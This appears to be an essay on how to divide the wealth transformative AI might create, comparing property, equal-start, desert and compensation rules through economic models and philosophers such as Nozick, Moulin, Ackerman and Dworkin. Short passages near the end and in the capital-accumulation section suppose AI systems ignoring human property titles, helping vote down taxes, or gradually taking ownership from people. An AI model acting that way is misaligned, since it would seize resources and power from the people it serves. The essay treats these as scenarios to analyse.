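# Dividing the Wealth Created by Transformative AI: Equal Starting Shares, Desert and Compensation

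## What is to be divided, and four ways to divide it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, mainly by doing most of the work that people now do for pay. Economists have started to consider this scenario in detail. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, describe a conference at Stanford in September 2025 whose participants had to assume that the technology exists and work out the consequences for their own fields.

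Transformative AI may change who receives income. Most households live mainly on wages. If machines do the work, the money employers now pay in wages will go to the machines' owners, and most people own few machines or none. Whether that would be fair is a question of distributive justice, the part of political philosophy concerned with who should have what. There are four prominent approaches to dividing the wealth. The first lets owners keep what they own. The second divides the wealth equally from a fixed starting date and disregards everything that happened earlier. The third rewards people for what they contributed or how they behaved. The fourth compensates people for past wrongs, losses and unequal starts in life.

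### How income could move from wages to owners

The capital share is the part of total income that goes to owners of assets rather than to workers. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, expect that a large rise in the capital share would greatly increase inequality, even if many well-paid jobs survive. Wealth is much more concentrated than wages.

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, explains the mechanism with three production functions, formulas that relate an economy's output Y to its inputs. Before industrialisation, Y = A F(T, L), where A is the level of technology, T is land and L is labour. The supply of land was fixed, and the population grew until wages covered only subsistence. In the industrial economy, Y = A F(K, L), where K is capital, such as machinery and buildings. Capital can grow much faster than the population, so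 labour became the scarce input, and wages in rich countries rose along with output, which grew roughly twentyfold. Korinek then supposes that AI can do any cognitive task a person can (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) and that robots soon do the physical tasks. The formula becomes Y = A F(K, L + M), where M is machine work, supplied by computing power and robots.

The plus sign means that a unit of machine work can exactly replace a unit of human work, so both earn the same. Owners can also keep adding to M. Suppose there are 100 units of human work and 900 units of machine work. Workers then receive a tenth of what all this work earns, and the owners of the machines receive the rest. With ten times as many machines, workers receive about one per cent. Korinek expects the wage to fall as well, since work is no longer scarce.

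Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) says that in every standard model of automation and growth, workers' share of income falls towards zero if automation goes far enough. In Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the share also falls towards zero, even though people still have some work to do. Wages in that model settle at the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker, while output keeps growing with the supply of computing power.

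Wages can rise even as labour's share of output falls. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers labour's share if and only if the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI, a measure of how readily employers switch between them when relative prices change, is greater than one. At the paper's baseline settings, a ten per cent larger stock of AI raises wages by about 0.35 per cent and output by about 1.38 per cent, so labour's share falls from 53 to roughly 52.5 per cent. The rules of division can lead to different conclusions in such a case, because the average worker has no loss to be compensated, but an egalitarian may still object that most of the gain did not go to wages.

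The prediction that labour's share of income will vanish fails if machines remain unable to do some essential job. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) combines cognitive and physical work in a Cobb–Douglas production function, with an exponent β on physical work. If only people can do one indispensable physical task, labour's share tends to β and stays there, however much computing power accumulates. This result depends on a strong assumption, because in a Cobb–Douglas function each input's share equals its exponent whatever the quantities. But the idea does not depend on that formula alone. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI can do some essential tasks but not others, and workers move into the remaining ones, where they are scarce and well paid.

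The results of Korinek's simulations with Donghyun Suh depend on the same point. If the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit and AI passes it within 20 years, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete, with growth reaching 18 per cent a year. If AI needs only five years, the collapse begins in year three. If there are always harder tasks left for people, a burst of automation can depress wages temporarily, but they recover as capital accumulates. If harder tasks never run out and automation is slower, growth is about 2 per cent a year and wages roughly keep pace. The economists therefore disagree less about the mechanism than about what machines, especially robots, will eventually be able to do. Korinek also lists work that people may reserve for humans by choice or by law, such as judging, sport, therapy and religious rites, though he thinks much of it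 will shrink.

Income has not yet shifted nearly as much as it does in these models, but in the United States it has moved in the same direction. Main Street Independent (2026), in *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, cites Commerce Department figures that put workers' pay and benefits at 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. That year is on course to be the only one since 1929 in which less than half of the country's income went to workers. The other 50.4 per cent is not all capital income, because it also includes taxes on production, the wear and tear of equipment, and the earnings of the self-employed, which are partly pay for work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* uses another measure, which was also at a record low. Labour's share in the United States was already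 drifting down before the current AI systems existed, so these figures show how income is divided today but are poor evidence of AI's effect on it.

Investors expect large profits from owning AI. In November 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026). That is about $3,700 for each resident of the United States, or about $150 for each person alive, although nobody could hand it out as cash because a valuation is a bet on future profits.

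### What a rule of division has to settle

The difference between $3,700 and $150 comes entirely from the choice of claimants, the people or groups that a rule counts when it assigns shares. The claimants might be a company's shareholders, the citizens of the country where it has its headquarters, or everyone. They might also include heirs who claim on behalf of the dead. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* includes a scenario in which the AI systems themselves take a growing part of output, and people divide what remains.

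The natural candidate for the pool to be divided is the windfall, meaning the extra wealth that transformative AI creates. Some of it will go to owners of assets other than AI companies. Korinek points out that chips and robots will get cheaper as factories make more of them, while land, energy and raw materials may rise in relative price because they are harder to reproduce. A landowner could therefore profit from AI without owning any. Patents and copyrights also make ideas scarce by law, which lets their holders charge more for them. Korinek suggests a narrow pool, made up of a small share of the additional output. It would go to workers whose labour has lost value, so that in principle nobody ends up worse off than before. An advocate of a fresh equal start might want a much wider pool that includes every productive asset, old and new.

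A rule also needs facts about the claimants. Moulin, in *Fair Distribution*, begins from Aristotle's maxim that equals should receive equal treatment and unequals unequal treatment, in proportion to their relevant similarities and differences. Hardly anyone rejects this maxim, because it leaves open the hard question of which similarities and differences are relevant. *Fair Division of Manna* (Moulin 2016) partly answers that question by saying that a difference calls for compensation if people are not responsible for it, and for reward or penalty if they are. This works well enough for an office worker whose job disappears, but less well for a gifted engineer, who is responsible for working long hours but hardly responsible for being talented.

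Finally, a society has to choose a starting date, when it assigns shares afresh and ignores earlier events. The choice affects who gains and who loses. If only gains made after that date enter the pool, shareholders keep the rise in AI share prices when the date is set after the rise, but an earlier date puts the rise into the pool.

### Historical and time-slice principles

In *Distributive Justice*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) distinguishes between two kinds of principle. Under a current time-slice principle, the justice of a distribution depends only on who holds what at one moment, whereas under a historical principle it depends on how people came to hold it. Suppose that one person has ten and another has five, and then they trade places. The two distributions have the same structure, so anyone who accepts a time-slice principle has to call them equally just. Before judging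 the distributions, anyone who accepts a historical principle will want to know what the two people did.

Nozick thinks that most people take the historical view once they consider cases. Nobody judges the treatment of a convicted murderer only by how little the prisoner now has. He adds that a socialist who believes workers are entitled to the full product of their labour would object to a society with the right pattern of large and small shares if workers and owners of capital had received each other's shares. Socialists and libertarians can therefore agree that history matters while disagreeing about which history creates a claim. Nozick also argues that looking at several moments in a row, and giving more now to those who had less before, doesn't solve the problem because the judgment still rests on holdings alone.

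This distinction is easily confused with the one between patterned and unpatterned principles. Nozick calls a principle patterned if it makes shares vary with some characteristic of people, such as merit, need or usefulness. Distribution by moral merit is both patterned and historical, since merit depends on past conduct, while distribution by IQ is patterned but not historical. Schmidtz (2012), in *Nozick*, therefore holds that the serious problem Nozick found in time-slice principles does not extend to every patterned principle. A rule for dividing AI wealth that rewards contribution is both patterned and historical, so the objection to ignoring the past does not apply to it. Nozick's own theory, on which people are entitled to whatever they justly acquired or received, is historical but not patterned.

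Equal division from a starting date is partly a time-slice rule and partly a historical one. The time-slice part is severe, since nothing anyone did before the date affects their starting share. If people may then save, trade and give away their shares, later holdings depend on history again.

### The flute

Moulin, an economist who works on fair division, sorts the possible reasons for unequal shares into compensation, reward, exogenous rights and fitness. He illustrates them in that order with a story he traces to Plato, in which four children want one flute. The first child has far fewer toys than the others. The second worked hard to clean and repair the flute. The third child's father owns it, though he does not care for it. The fourth plays the flute well, and everybody would enjoy the music.

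Compensation sets shares so that people end up equal in something that matters more than the resource itself, such as the health, nourishment or opportunity they get from it. A pregnant woman therefore gets more food than an elderly man. Reward adjusts shares for voluntary acts, such as effort, sacrifice, achievement and wrongdoing. Moulin warns that "the fruit of my own labor" gives a definite share only when one person's product can be separated from another's. Even people who fish in the same lake don't meet that condition.

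Exogenous rights divide a resource without regard to who needs it, who earned it or who would use it best. They can be unequal, as with private property, or equal, as with the vote. Under fitness, resources go where they do the most good. Suppose one child in a group will get a flute. If n children hear the music, a is the quality of the child's playing and b is the child's pleasure in being the player, the total benefit is na + b, and the flute goes to the best flutist. Compensation might instead have the children take turns.

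| Rule for dividing AI wealth | Facts it requires | How far back they go | Moulin's principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep what one owns | Who acquired what, and by what means | To the first acquisition | Exogenous rights, unequal |
| Divide equally from a starting date | Who is a claimant on that date | To the starting date | Exogenous rights, equal |
| Reward contribution or conduct | Who did what, with what effect or effort | To the start of the work or conduct | Reward |
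| Compensate for wrongs, losses and unequal starts | Who suffered what, and how much | To the wrong, the loss or a person's birth | Compensation, partly reward |

The last row is untidy because Moulin classes amends for hardships suffered by someone's ancestors as reward, along with the veteran's pension and the reckless driver's insurance premium. Such amends depend on what people did in the past, so a descendant who is now rich might still have a claim. Compensation in his sense depends on a present disadvantage.

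Fitness has no row in the table because none of the four rules is based on it. People use it as a supporting argument, for instance when they say that AI should stay with the people who run it best, or that money does more good among the poor.

Ekici, Ertemel and Yenmez (2026) retell the story in *Rawlsian equity* and describe cases in which most of these grounds are missing. New students waiting for dormitory rooms did not build the dormitory and have no earlier title to it, and fitness is hardly relevant, so Ekici and colleagues conclude that compensation is the only principle left. Moulin's list also allows for an equal right for each student, which a lottery would respect. AI wealth is different because people built the systems, wrote the texts that trained them and hold shares in the companies. Dividing it equally from a starting date would mean treating everyone like the new students,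 despite these differences.

### One windfall and four people

An invented case makes the rules easier to compare. A one-off windfall of 1,000 units arises from an AI system, and the total stays at 1,000 however people divide it. Four people have some connection with it:

- The owner has the AI. Alone, the owner could have made 200. With the writer's texts, the owner made 1,000.
- The writer produced those texts, and the owner used them without paying.
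- The clerk lost earnings worth 100 to the AI.
- The heir had a grandparent whom someone robbed, sixty years ago, of an asset then worth 50. That asset helped to fund the owner's business.

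## Keeping what one owns when AI arrives

If a society adopts no new rule, existing property law applies, and whoever owns the AI systems when they replace human workers keeps whatever the systems earn. In the example of the four people, the owner receives all 1,000 units. The writer, the clerk and the heir receive nothing, and the clerk is 100 units worse off than before. Applying the rule requires no new agreement, only current legal titles, which share registers and land registries already record. Defending it morally requires more than a current title, because a registered owner may have stolen the property.

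### Frozen and diverging fortunes

After the first payout, a fortune's growth depends on its returns and how much of them its owner saves. If a fortune W earns a return r each year, and its owner reinvests a fraction s of that return and spends the rest, it is worth W(1 + sr)^t after t years. The ratio of the first owner's fortune to the second's therefore changes by a factor of ((1 + s₁r₁)/(1 + s₂r₂))^t.

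If both people save the same fraction and earn the same return, this factor is 1 and their relative wealth does not change. If the owner starts with 1,000 and the clerk with 100, and both reinvest everything at 20 per cent a year, their wealth grows to about 237,000 and 23,700 after thirty years. The clerk is 237 times richer, but the owner still has ten times as much as the clerk. If the owner earns 30 per cent instead, the owner ends up with about 2.6 million, which is 110 times the clerk's wealth, so the ratio between them grows about elevenfold. Unequal saving also widens the ratio, which grows nearly fourteenfold if both earn 20 per cent but the clerk has to live on half of the return. The heir stays at zero in every case, having no savings and no wages to invest.

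Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, on Astral Codex Ten, starts from a case in which relative wealth is frozen because everyone can use equally good AI investment advisers and every fortune grows at about the same rate. It then gives eight reasons why the freeze might not happen or might not matter. Some are familiar, such as taxation and large families, which can split a fortune into sixteen parts after two generations with four children each. Another depends on very high returns. If money grew a thousandfold in a year, someone who invested half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spent it all would still be living on $50,000. The widest gap might then be between people who were alive early enough to invest and people born later.

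### Why early wealth might last

*Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (Christiano 2014) describes a simple model in which the freeze is the normal state. Each period's resources produce the next period's, and whoever controls the first controls the second. The model treats resources as controlled by values rather than people, because one person may spend money on conflicting aims. Some values are patient, meaning that they favour investing everything. If all values were patient, total resources would grow and every share would stay the same. If only some are, the shares of the others gradually shrink until the most patient values control nearly everything, and shares then stop changing. Someone who received 1 per cent of the world's resources at that point could keep 1 per cent for a very long time.

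The model describes the present world badly, as Christiano admits. People are the most important resource, and nobody can own the next generation, who form their own values. Someone with 1 per cent of the world's capital receives only about 0.3 per cent of world output, because most output goes to wages. Governments then tax the owner's share. After the owner dies, no one who manages the capital will share the owner's aims exactly.

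Machine intelligence could remove each of these obstacles. An owner could choose the values of new machines. The owner of 1 per cent of the capital would also own 1 per cent of the workers, and a machine manager with exactly the owner's aims could stay in office indefinitely. Christiano suggests that machines might also win political representation, and an owner's machines would then help vote down redistributive taxes. This last step looks the weakest. If people keep the vote and machines never get it, a parliament can still tax the largest fortunes, and the model fails for one of the same reasons it does today. Christiano calls the prediction plausible but far from certain, and says it is not a claim about what would be fair.

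Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, reach a similar result by building on the economist Thomas Piketty. Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit unless wars, spendthrift heirs or strong redistribution interrupt it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. An extra hammer is worth little when there are no more hands to use it, so when the rich accumulate capital, returns fall and wages rise. Once robots can supply the hands, this no longer holds inequality back, and it grows as Piketty described.

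Trammell and Patel measure income inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and approaches 1 if one person has all of it. It is 0.42 for income in the United States before redistribution, and the highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. They suggest that with full automation it might settle at something like 0.95, but only if everyone faces the same tax rate, suffers no shocks to their wealth, saves at the same rate and earns the same return. If the rich save at a higher rate and earn higher returns, inequality keeps growing.

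The starting point is so unequal because of what people own. The wealthiest 1 per cent of American households hold 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares that households own, and the bottom half hold 1 per cent. Housing makes up about half of the poorer group's wealth, and a cheap house does not help to build or run robots. Capital's share of income could therefore rise towards 100 per cent without the owners of a modest home gaining much.

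Unequal returns are less certain. Trammell and Patel note that fast-growing companies often stay private, where only large investors can buy in, and that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. They also concede that AI could make young companies easier to value, or small savings easier to pool, which would narrow the gap in returns. The size of that gap matters a great deal. If one fortune earns 21 per cent a year and another earns 20, the ratio between them grows by only 28 per cent in thirty years, compared with elevenfold at 30 and 20 per cent.

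The argument applies to countries too. Poor countries have been catching up by importing machines for their underused workers to operate. If labour no longer matters, a country's relative income per person will stay roughly proportional to the capital it started with. Natural resources would not compensate for this soon, since they earn only about 5 per cent of world income.

Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep, progressive and global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to contain inequality. They expect it to slow growth, because growth would now come from saving, and capital to leave any country that imposes it alone. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax, so that all new investment goes to the other. The low-tax country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after around a decade if the return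 is 5 per cent, and in less than a year if it is 100 per cent. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separates the claim that labour's share will fall to zero from the claim that only such a tax could then help. The second claim does need its own argument, since Trammell and Patel themselves note that a tax on consumption could also equalise incomes after tax, though it would slow growth similarly.

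Their conclusion follows almost arithmetically from its premises, but it depends on more premises than the conditions they list. People must survive the arrival of machines that outperform them at everything, keep owning capital, and invest it sensibly while machines far outthink them. Somebody must enforce property claims of unlimited size. The tax proposal also requires a government that can collect from the richest owners in history. If such a government exists and answers to voters, it is hard to see why it would let inequality become so extreme in the first place. Inequality may also not be the main problem in such a world. If the poorest person lived in perfect health on a thousand times today's average income, a neighbour's far greater fortune would do little obvious harm unless it bought power over other people.

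### Saving to be rich when AI arrives

People who expect shares to follow ownership have a reason to act before AI arrives. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, works out what they would do. In the model, AI arrives at an uncertain date and replaces all human labour at once. The total amount of labour stays the same, but it now consists of AI labour, and households receive portions of it according to their wealth on that date. A household with capital k, in an economy where average capital is K, receives

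l = (k/K)^λ ÷ (the average of (k/K)^λ over all households).

The exponent λ (lambda) sets how strongly the allotment follows wealth. If λ = 0, every household gets the same amount, as though the government had given each one an AI worker to replace its own labour. If λ = 1, a household with 10 per cent more wealth gets 10 per cent more AI labour. If one household has ten times the wealth of another, it gets 91 per cent of their combined AI labour when λ = 1, 99 per cent when λ = 2 and 99.99 per cent when λ = 4. Maresca takes λ = 1 as the baseline and thinks the true value may well be higher.

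Maresca models the date of AI's arrival by fitting probability curves to two sets of forecasts, one by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The Metaculus forecasts put more weight on the near future. In the model, productivity grows by 1.8 per cent a year before AI and by 30 per cent a year afterwards. Capital's share of output is 36 per cent, and 2.5 per cent of the capital stock wears out each year.

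In this setting, capital has two uses. It earns a return, and it also secures a larger claim on AI labour. A bond offers only the first, so nobody will lend unless the interest rate makes up for the lost claim. The extra reward for holding capital is p × (λ/k) × V. Here p is the chance that AI arrives next year, λ/k is the additional AI labour that one more unit of capital would secure, and V is the value to the household of all the wages which that labour would later earn. The premium disappears if AI is impossible, or if λ = 0. These are the interest rates in the first year after households start to expect AI:

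| How AI labour follows wealth | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | Thirty-year rate, Cotra | Thirty-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (λ = 0) | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| In proportion (λ = 1) | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| More than in proportion (λ = 2) | 10.50% | 17.70% | 12.88% | 14.11% |
| Much more (λ = 4) | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

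Most of the effect comes from the first increase in λ, from 0 to 1. Saving changes even more than interest rates do. Households begin by saving about 80 per cent of output, whereas with λ = 0 their saving is negative for the first 5 to 12 years, because they expect to be much richer later and start spending early. No household gets ahead of the others, because all households in the model are alike and save the same amount. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is individually best and everyone ends up worse off than if they had all held back.

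No real economy is likely to save 80 per cent of its output, and Maresca calls the figure extreme. Most households do not share the forecasters' expectations, and many could not save much more if they did. Because the model assumes that all households are alike, it also cannot show how far the rich would pull ahead. The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size, because people will give up a good deal to be wealthy on a certain day if their wealth that day determines their share of everything afterwards. Letting people keep what they own can therefore distort their behaviour years before it pays anybody, even though it may seem to be the rule that disturbs them least.

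### Just acquisition, just transfer and Locke's proviso

Nozick's theory is the best-known moral defence of keeping what one owns. A holding is just if the person justly acquired it when nobody owned it, or received it through a voluntary exchange or gift from someone entitled to it. A further principle, rectification, deals with holdings acquired in other ways. To show why later inequality can be just, Nozick imagines that a million spectators each pay 25 cents extra to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season with $250,000. Whatever distribution they started from, the spectators chose to give up their 25 cents, and nobody else lost anything. The shareholders of an AI company could likewise argue that customers chose to pay for its services, engineers chose to accept its salaries and chip firms chose to sell to it.

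This defence is difficult for the owner in the example, who used the writer's texts without paying. Whether that was unjust depends on whether writers have a right to forbid such use, and libertarians disagree about this. Part of the money behind the business can also be traced to a robbery, which calls for rectification. Nozick's theory therefore might not entitle the owner to the 1,000 that property law grants. Some critics also complain that real early investors raised the risk of a catastrophe for everyone.

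John Locke held in 1689 that people may make unowned things their own by working on them, but only where there is "enough, and as good, left in common for others". Nozick named this condition the Lockean proviso and gave it a weak form, under which taking ownership of something must not make others worse off than they would be if everyone could still use it. Losing the chance to own it themselves does not count.

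An AI model seems to pass this test fairly easily. Nozick discusses a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common materials and sells it only on the researcher's own terms. Others are no worse off, since the drug did not exist before and they can still get the materials. An AI developer is in much the same position as long as rivals can still obtain chips, electricity and data. Nozick adds that patents should expire, because somebody else might have made the same invention independently. Several AI companies are often working towards the same thing, so a permanent and exclusive right would take from the public what a competitor would soon have offered.

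The land, minerals and energy that AI runs on are harder cases, because one owner's gain leaves less for others. Spafford (2023), in *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, argues that nobody can meet the proviso for any natural resource, since every appropriation leaves others worse off in a way it forbids. If so, AI owners have no title to the land under their data centres, but nobody else has title to land either. According to *The Problem of Property* (2024), Nozick's version of the proviso is too easy to meet and gives workers nothing for their claim to the land.

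All this ownership taken together can also leave people worse off than if nobody had owned anything. If every field and spring has an owner, someone with no savings whose labour is worth nothing could not even live by foraging. Nozick limits property rights in such cases. He argues that someone who justly bought a water hole in a desert may not charge whatever they like once all the others have dried up. He applies the same limit to holdings that become harmful only in combination, through many transfers that were each harmless.

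AI owners would therefore owe something to people without assets, but possibly not very much. The proviso compares these people's lives with life in a world without private property, which would be poor, so cheap goods or a small payment might be enough. In the example, Nozick would probably not count the clerk's loss, because a competitor who wins customers takes nothing to which the clerk had a right. If the loss does count, the owner can pay the clerk 100 and keep 900, since Nozick allows an appropriation that would otherwise break the proviso if the owner compensates those it harms. Owning AI can thus meet the weak form of the proviso, provided that nobody falls below that low standard. But "as good" can also mean as good as the owner's own share, and on that reading the proviso supports equal division rather than this rule.

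### Letting anyone buy in

A defender of existing property can answer part of the complaint about exclusion by letting more people own AI. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under rules set by a government, and that people and states worldwide be allowed to buy their shares. In one version, a single American company issues shares that carry equal rights to profits but have 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, while those with more votes might go only to founders and to citizens of countries that accept certain rules on responsible AI. No country could hold more than, say, 20 per cent. The American government would keep the power to block unsafe products but would promise not to nationalise the company or impose punitive taxes on it.

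Elsewhere Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo", or more exactly something the status quo resembles imperfectly. Its appeal is partly practical, because company law already exists and works, whereas a new international body might take years to set up. Foreign investment would also give powerful people in rival countries a reason to protect the project rather than race against it or sabotage it.

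People could buy shares in AI companies if they had spare money and access to a stock exchange or a fund. In June 2025, when Bostrom was writing, anyone with a brokerage account could buy shares in Alphabet, Meta or the makers of AI chips, but several leading AI companies were private and open mainly to large institutions. The richest 1 per cent of people own almost half of the world's wealth. Bostrom acknowledges that each person in a poor country would have very little influence, and suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares on their behalf.

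Bostrom answers the charge that open investment is unfair by comparing it with nationalisation. The Gini coefficient for share ownership worldwide is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. If the United States nationalised AGI and gave every American an equal stake, the 4.2 per cent of humanity who live there would own everything, and the coefficient would be about 0.96. By this measure open investment is less unequal, but the difference is small next to the uncertainty in the estimate, and the poorest billions have practically nothing in either case. An equal stake for every person alive would have a coefficient of zero. Bostrom sets such schemes aside because the people who now hold power and money would not agree to them, which is an objection to their feasibility, not their fairness.

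Buying shares in AI also changes less than it seems to, because the price already includes the profits other investors expect. The buyer swaps one asset for another of about the same value. Suppose that, before the windfall, investors gave the owner's AI a one in ten chance of producing 1,000 units and otherwise expected nothing. The whole business would then sell for about 100. With 10 units of savings, the clerk could buy a tenth of it and would receive 100 if the AI succeeded, exactly enough to cover the lost earnings. Shares can therefore work as insurance against losing one's job to a machine. But open investment only lets people change what kind of property they hold when AI arrives, so it would not help the heir, who has no savings to buy shares with.

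### Whether property rights would survive

A property title is worth something only as long as somebody will enforce it. Owning gold did not protect the Aztecs from the Spanish. An AI system more powerful than any state could likewise ignore property titles. Even a system that cared deeply about human welfare might ignore them, since it would have no obvious reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took charge. Today's titles are safest if AI is powerful but obeys its developers or the law. Alexander thinks that companies and governments will try hard to build such AI, because each of them prefers a system that follows its orders to one that acts on its own moral judgment. He also thinks it fairly likely that governments would then tax the largest fortunes, so owners might not keep everything even if property law survived.

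Other writers argue that even an independent AI would have reasons to respect human property. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi proposes letting AI systems own property. They would then hesitate to rob people, because an AI that helps to break the system today may be its next victim. He adds in an AXRP interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), that the system would be extremely valuable to them. He thinks this kind of coordination protects property much more than human nature does. *AI Rights for Human Safety* likewise treats basic private law rights as the foundation of any future law for AGI. The argument's weak point is that AI systems might agree to respect one another's property but not that of humans, just as states have often seized a minority's property while protecting everyone else's. Assadi's argument is strongest if excluding humans would also endanger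 AI systems, for instance because each generation of AI would have to fear being excluded by the next.

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion without giving AI any rights. In a simple economic model, a greedy superintelligence with rivals limits what it takes from people because they could flee to a rival. Without rivals, it still limits what it takes, as a rational autocrat would, because it profits from what people produce and would lose by ruining them. But people under such an autocrat keep only what it finds unprofitable to take, which is much weaker protection than a property right. Restraint in the case without rivals also depends on human output being worth something, which full automation puts in doubt.

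People's share of wealth could shrink even if nobody broke the law. In a reply to Trammell and Patel, the researcher Jan Kulveit argues that rapid change will keep creating new forms of capital, that AI systems will understand these better than people do, and that ownership will therefore pass to the AIs until the human share is close to zero. Trammell and Patel had hoped that voters could keep control of the state even without economic power, partly because ordinary people might still be able to do great damage, for example with engineered viruses. Kulveit doubts that this would protect them, because a virus threatens people far more than it threatens a state that runs on machines, and such a state would have good reason to want fewer people at large who could release one.

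## Why divide equally from a fixed starting date

The argument for equal division begins with resources that nobody made or earned. If people come across such a resource together, nobody can claim a larger share because of something they did, so a rule for dividing it can ignore the past without missing anything relevant. Dividing the whole windfall equally gives each of the four people in the example 250 units. The clerk comes out 150 units ahead after subtracting lost earnings. The owner gets a quarter of what property law would allow, but still more than the 200 units they could have made alone.

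Defenders of equal division still have to explain why it is better than the alternatives. A lottery for all 1,000 units would also favour nobody in advance, although most people would rather have 250 for certain than a one in four chance of 1,000. Someone with a serious disability might have a stronger claim than the others, even though they did not make the resource. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, right-libertarians typically hold that a natural resource belongs to the first person who discovers it, works on it or merely claims it.

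### Manna on a new planet

In *Social Justice in the Liberal State* (1980), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman imagines settlers whose spaceship reaches an uninhabited planet. They find manna, an all-purpose resource, but not enough to give everyone all they want. Before anyone takes any, they discuss how to divide it, and Ackerman restricts the reasons they may give. Nobody may claim more by saying that their idea of a good life is better than someone else's, or that they are intrinsically superior. A painter, for instance, cannot demand extra manna by arguing that art is nobler than fishing. But every settler can say "I am at least as good as you are", and the restriction stops the others from disputing it. Ackerman concludes that each settler is entitled to an equal share.

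The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books in 1983, objected that the settlers' sentence is ambiguous. It may mean that nobody's supposed superiority can justify a political arrangement. All the settlers can accept that, but it only rules out some arguments for unequal shares without supporting equal ones. Or it may mean that the speaker's way of life is as good as everyone else's, which a settler with strong convictions can deny without asking for more manna. Ackerman's restriction also allows some arguments for inequality. A skilled farmer could ask for a larger share because everyone would then eat better, without claiming to be a better person.

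Dworkin seems right about the logic, but the settlers' situation supports equality even if Ackerman's restriction does not. They have just arrived, so nobody can appeal to past work, a contract or an old title. Anyone who wants more than an equal share has to argue from needs or from future benefits.

Ackerman would give each generation an equal start. At maturity, everyone receives as much as others of the same age, and at least as much as each of the first settlers did. He defends this with a dialogue between two settlers' families. Manic works hard, turns his equal share into a fortune and wants to leave it to his son. Depressive's son asks why he should not have the equal start that Manic had. Manic has no answer, but Dworkin replies that sharing out the manna on arrival took nothing from anybody, whereas an equal start for Depressive's son would override Manic's right to dispose of what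 he had fairly earned. The son could respond that nobody has an unlimited right to leave property to their children, but that would turn the dispute into one about property.

### An auction with equal tokens

An equal share of manna is easy to define because all manna is alike. Dworkin asked what an equal share would be when resources differ and people want different things. In his 1981 story, shipwreck survivors wash up without belongings on an uninhabited island with abundant resources. They look for a division that passes the envy test, meaning that nobody would prefer someone else's bundle of resources to their own (Pomona College, *Dworkin on equality of resources*). Envy here is a preference and need not involve resentment.

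Identical bundles always pass this test, even if one survivor hates most of what is in them. Dworkin therefore proposes an auction in which everyone starts with the same number of tokens (clamshells, in the version described in Prospect's *Sovereign Virtue*). An auctioneer divides the resources into lots and sets a price for each, which rises if too many people want the lot and falls if nobody does. According to *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, the auctioneer keeps dividing the lots until everything sells and nobody wants to run the auction again.

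Suppose two fishers and a farmer have 100 clamshells each, and the island has ten plots of beach and ten of farmland. A fisher values a beach plot at 3 and a farm plot at 1, and the farmer values them the other way round. The auctioneer first asks 15 shells for every plot. At that price the fishers together want 13⅓ beach plots, more than there are, while the farmer can afford only 6⅔ of the farm plots. The auctioneer then raises the price of beach and lowers the price of farmland. At 20 shells for a beach plot and 10 for a farm plot, every plot sells.

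| Survivor | Buys | Value of own plots | Value of the other kind of bundle | Value of a third of everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each fisher | 5 beach plots | 15 | 10 | 13⅓ |
| The farmer | 10 farm plots | 30 | 5 | 13⅓ |

Nobody would swap bundles, and everyone does better than they would with a third of everything. Beach is expensive because two people want it, so the farmer gets twice as many plots as a fisher for the same 100 shells. Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24* explains that price is the right measure here because the value of one person's share should reflect what other people lose by not having it.

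The auction defines what counts as an equal division when the pool contains different kinds of things, such as land, computing power and company shares. If the pool is 1,000 units of money, four payments of 250 pass the envy test without an auction. The auction does not prove that people should get equal shares, because it starts by giving everyone the same number of tokens.

### Equal shares of nature

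Left-libertarians reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Vallentyne (2012), in *Left-Libertarianism*, describes libertarians in general as believing that everyone fully owns themselves and can acquire natural resources. Left-libertarians add egalitarian limits on how much of those resources anyone may take. On this view, people can keep what they earn with their talents, but anyone who takes more than an equal share of natural resources owes something to everyone else.

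Steiner (2009), in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, argues for equal division. Because nothing comes from nothing, every made thing ultimately comes from natural resources and labour. The title to it can be no better than the titles to what went into it, much as Queen Elizabeth's claim to the English throne depends on William the Conqueror's. Steiner holds that people own their labour because they own themselves. But no one made the natural resources, and he adopts Locke's condition that whoever takes some must leave "enough and as good" for others. Once all natural resources have been claimed, none are left for others to take, so he concludes that each person is entitled to an equal share of their value.

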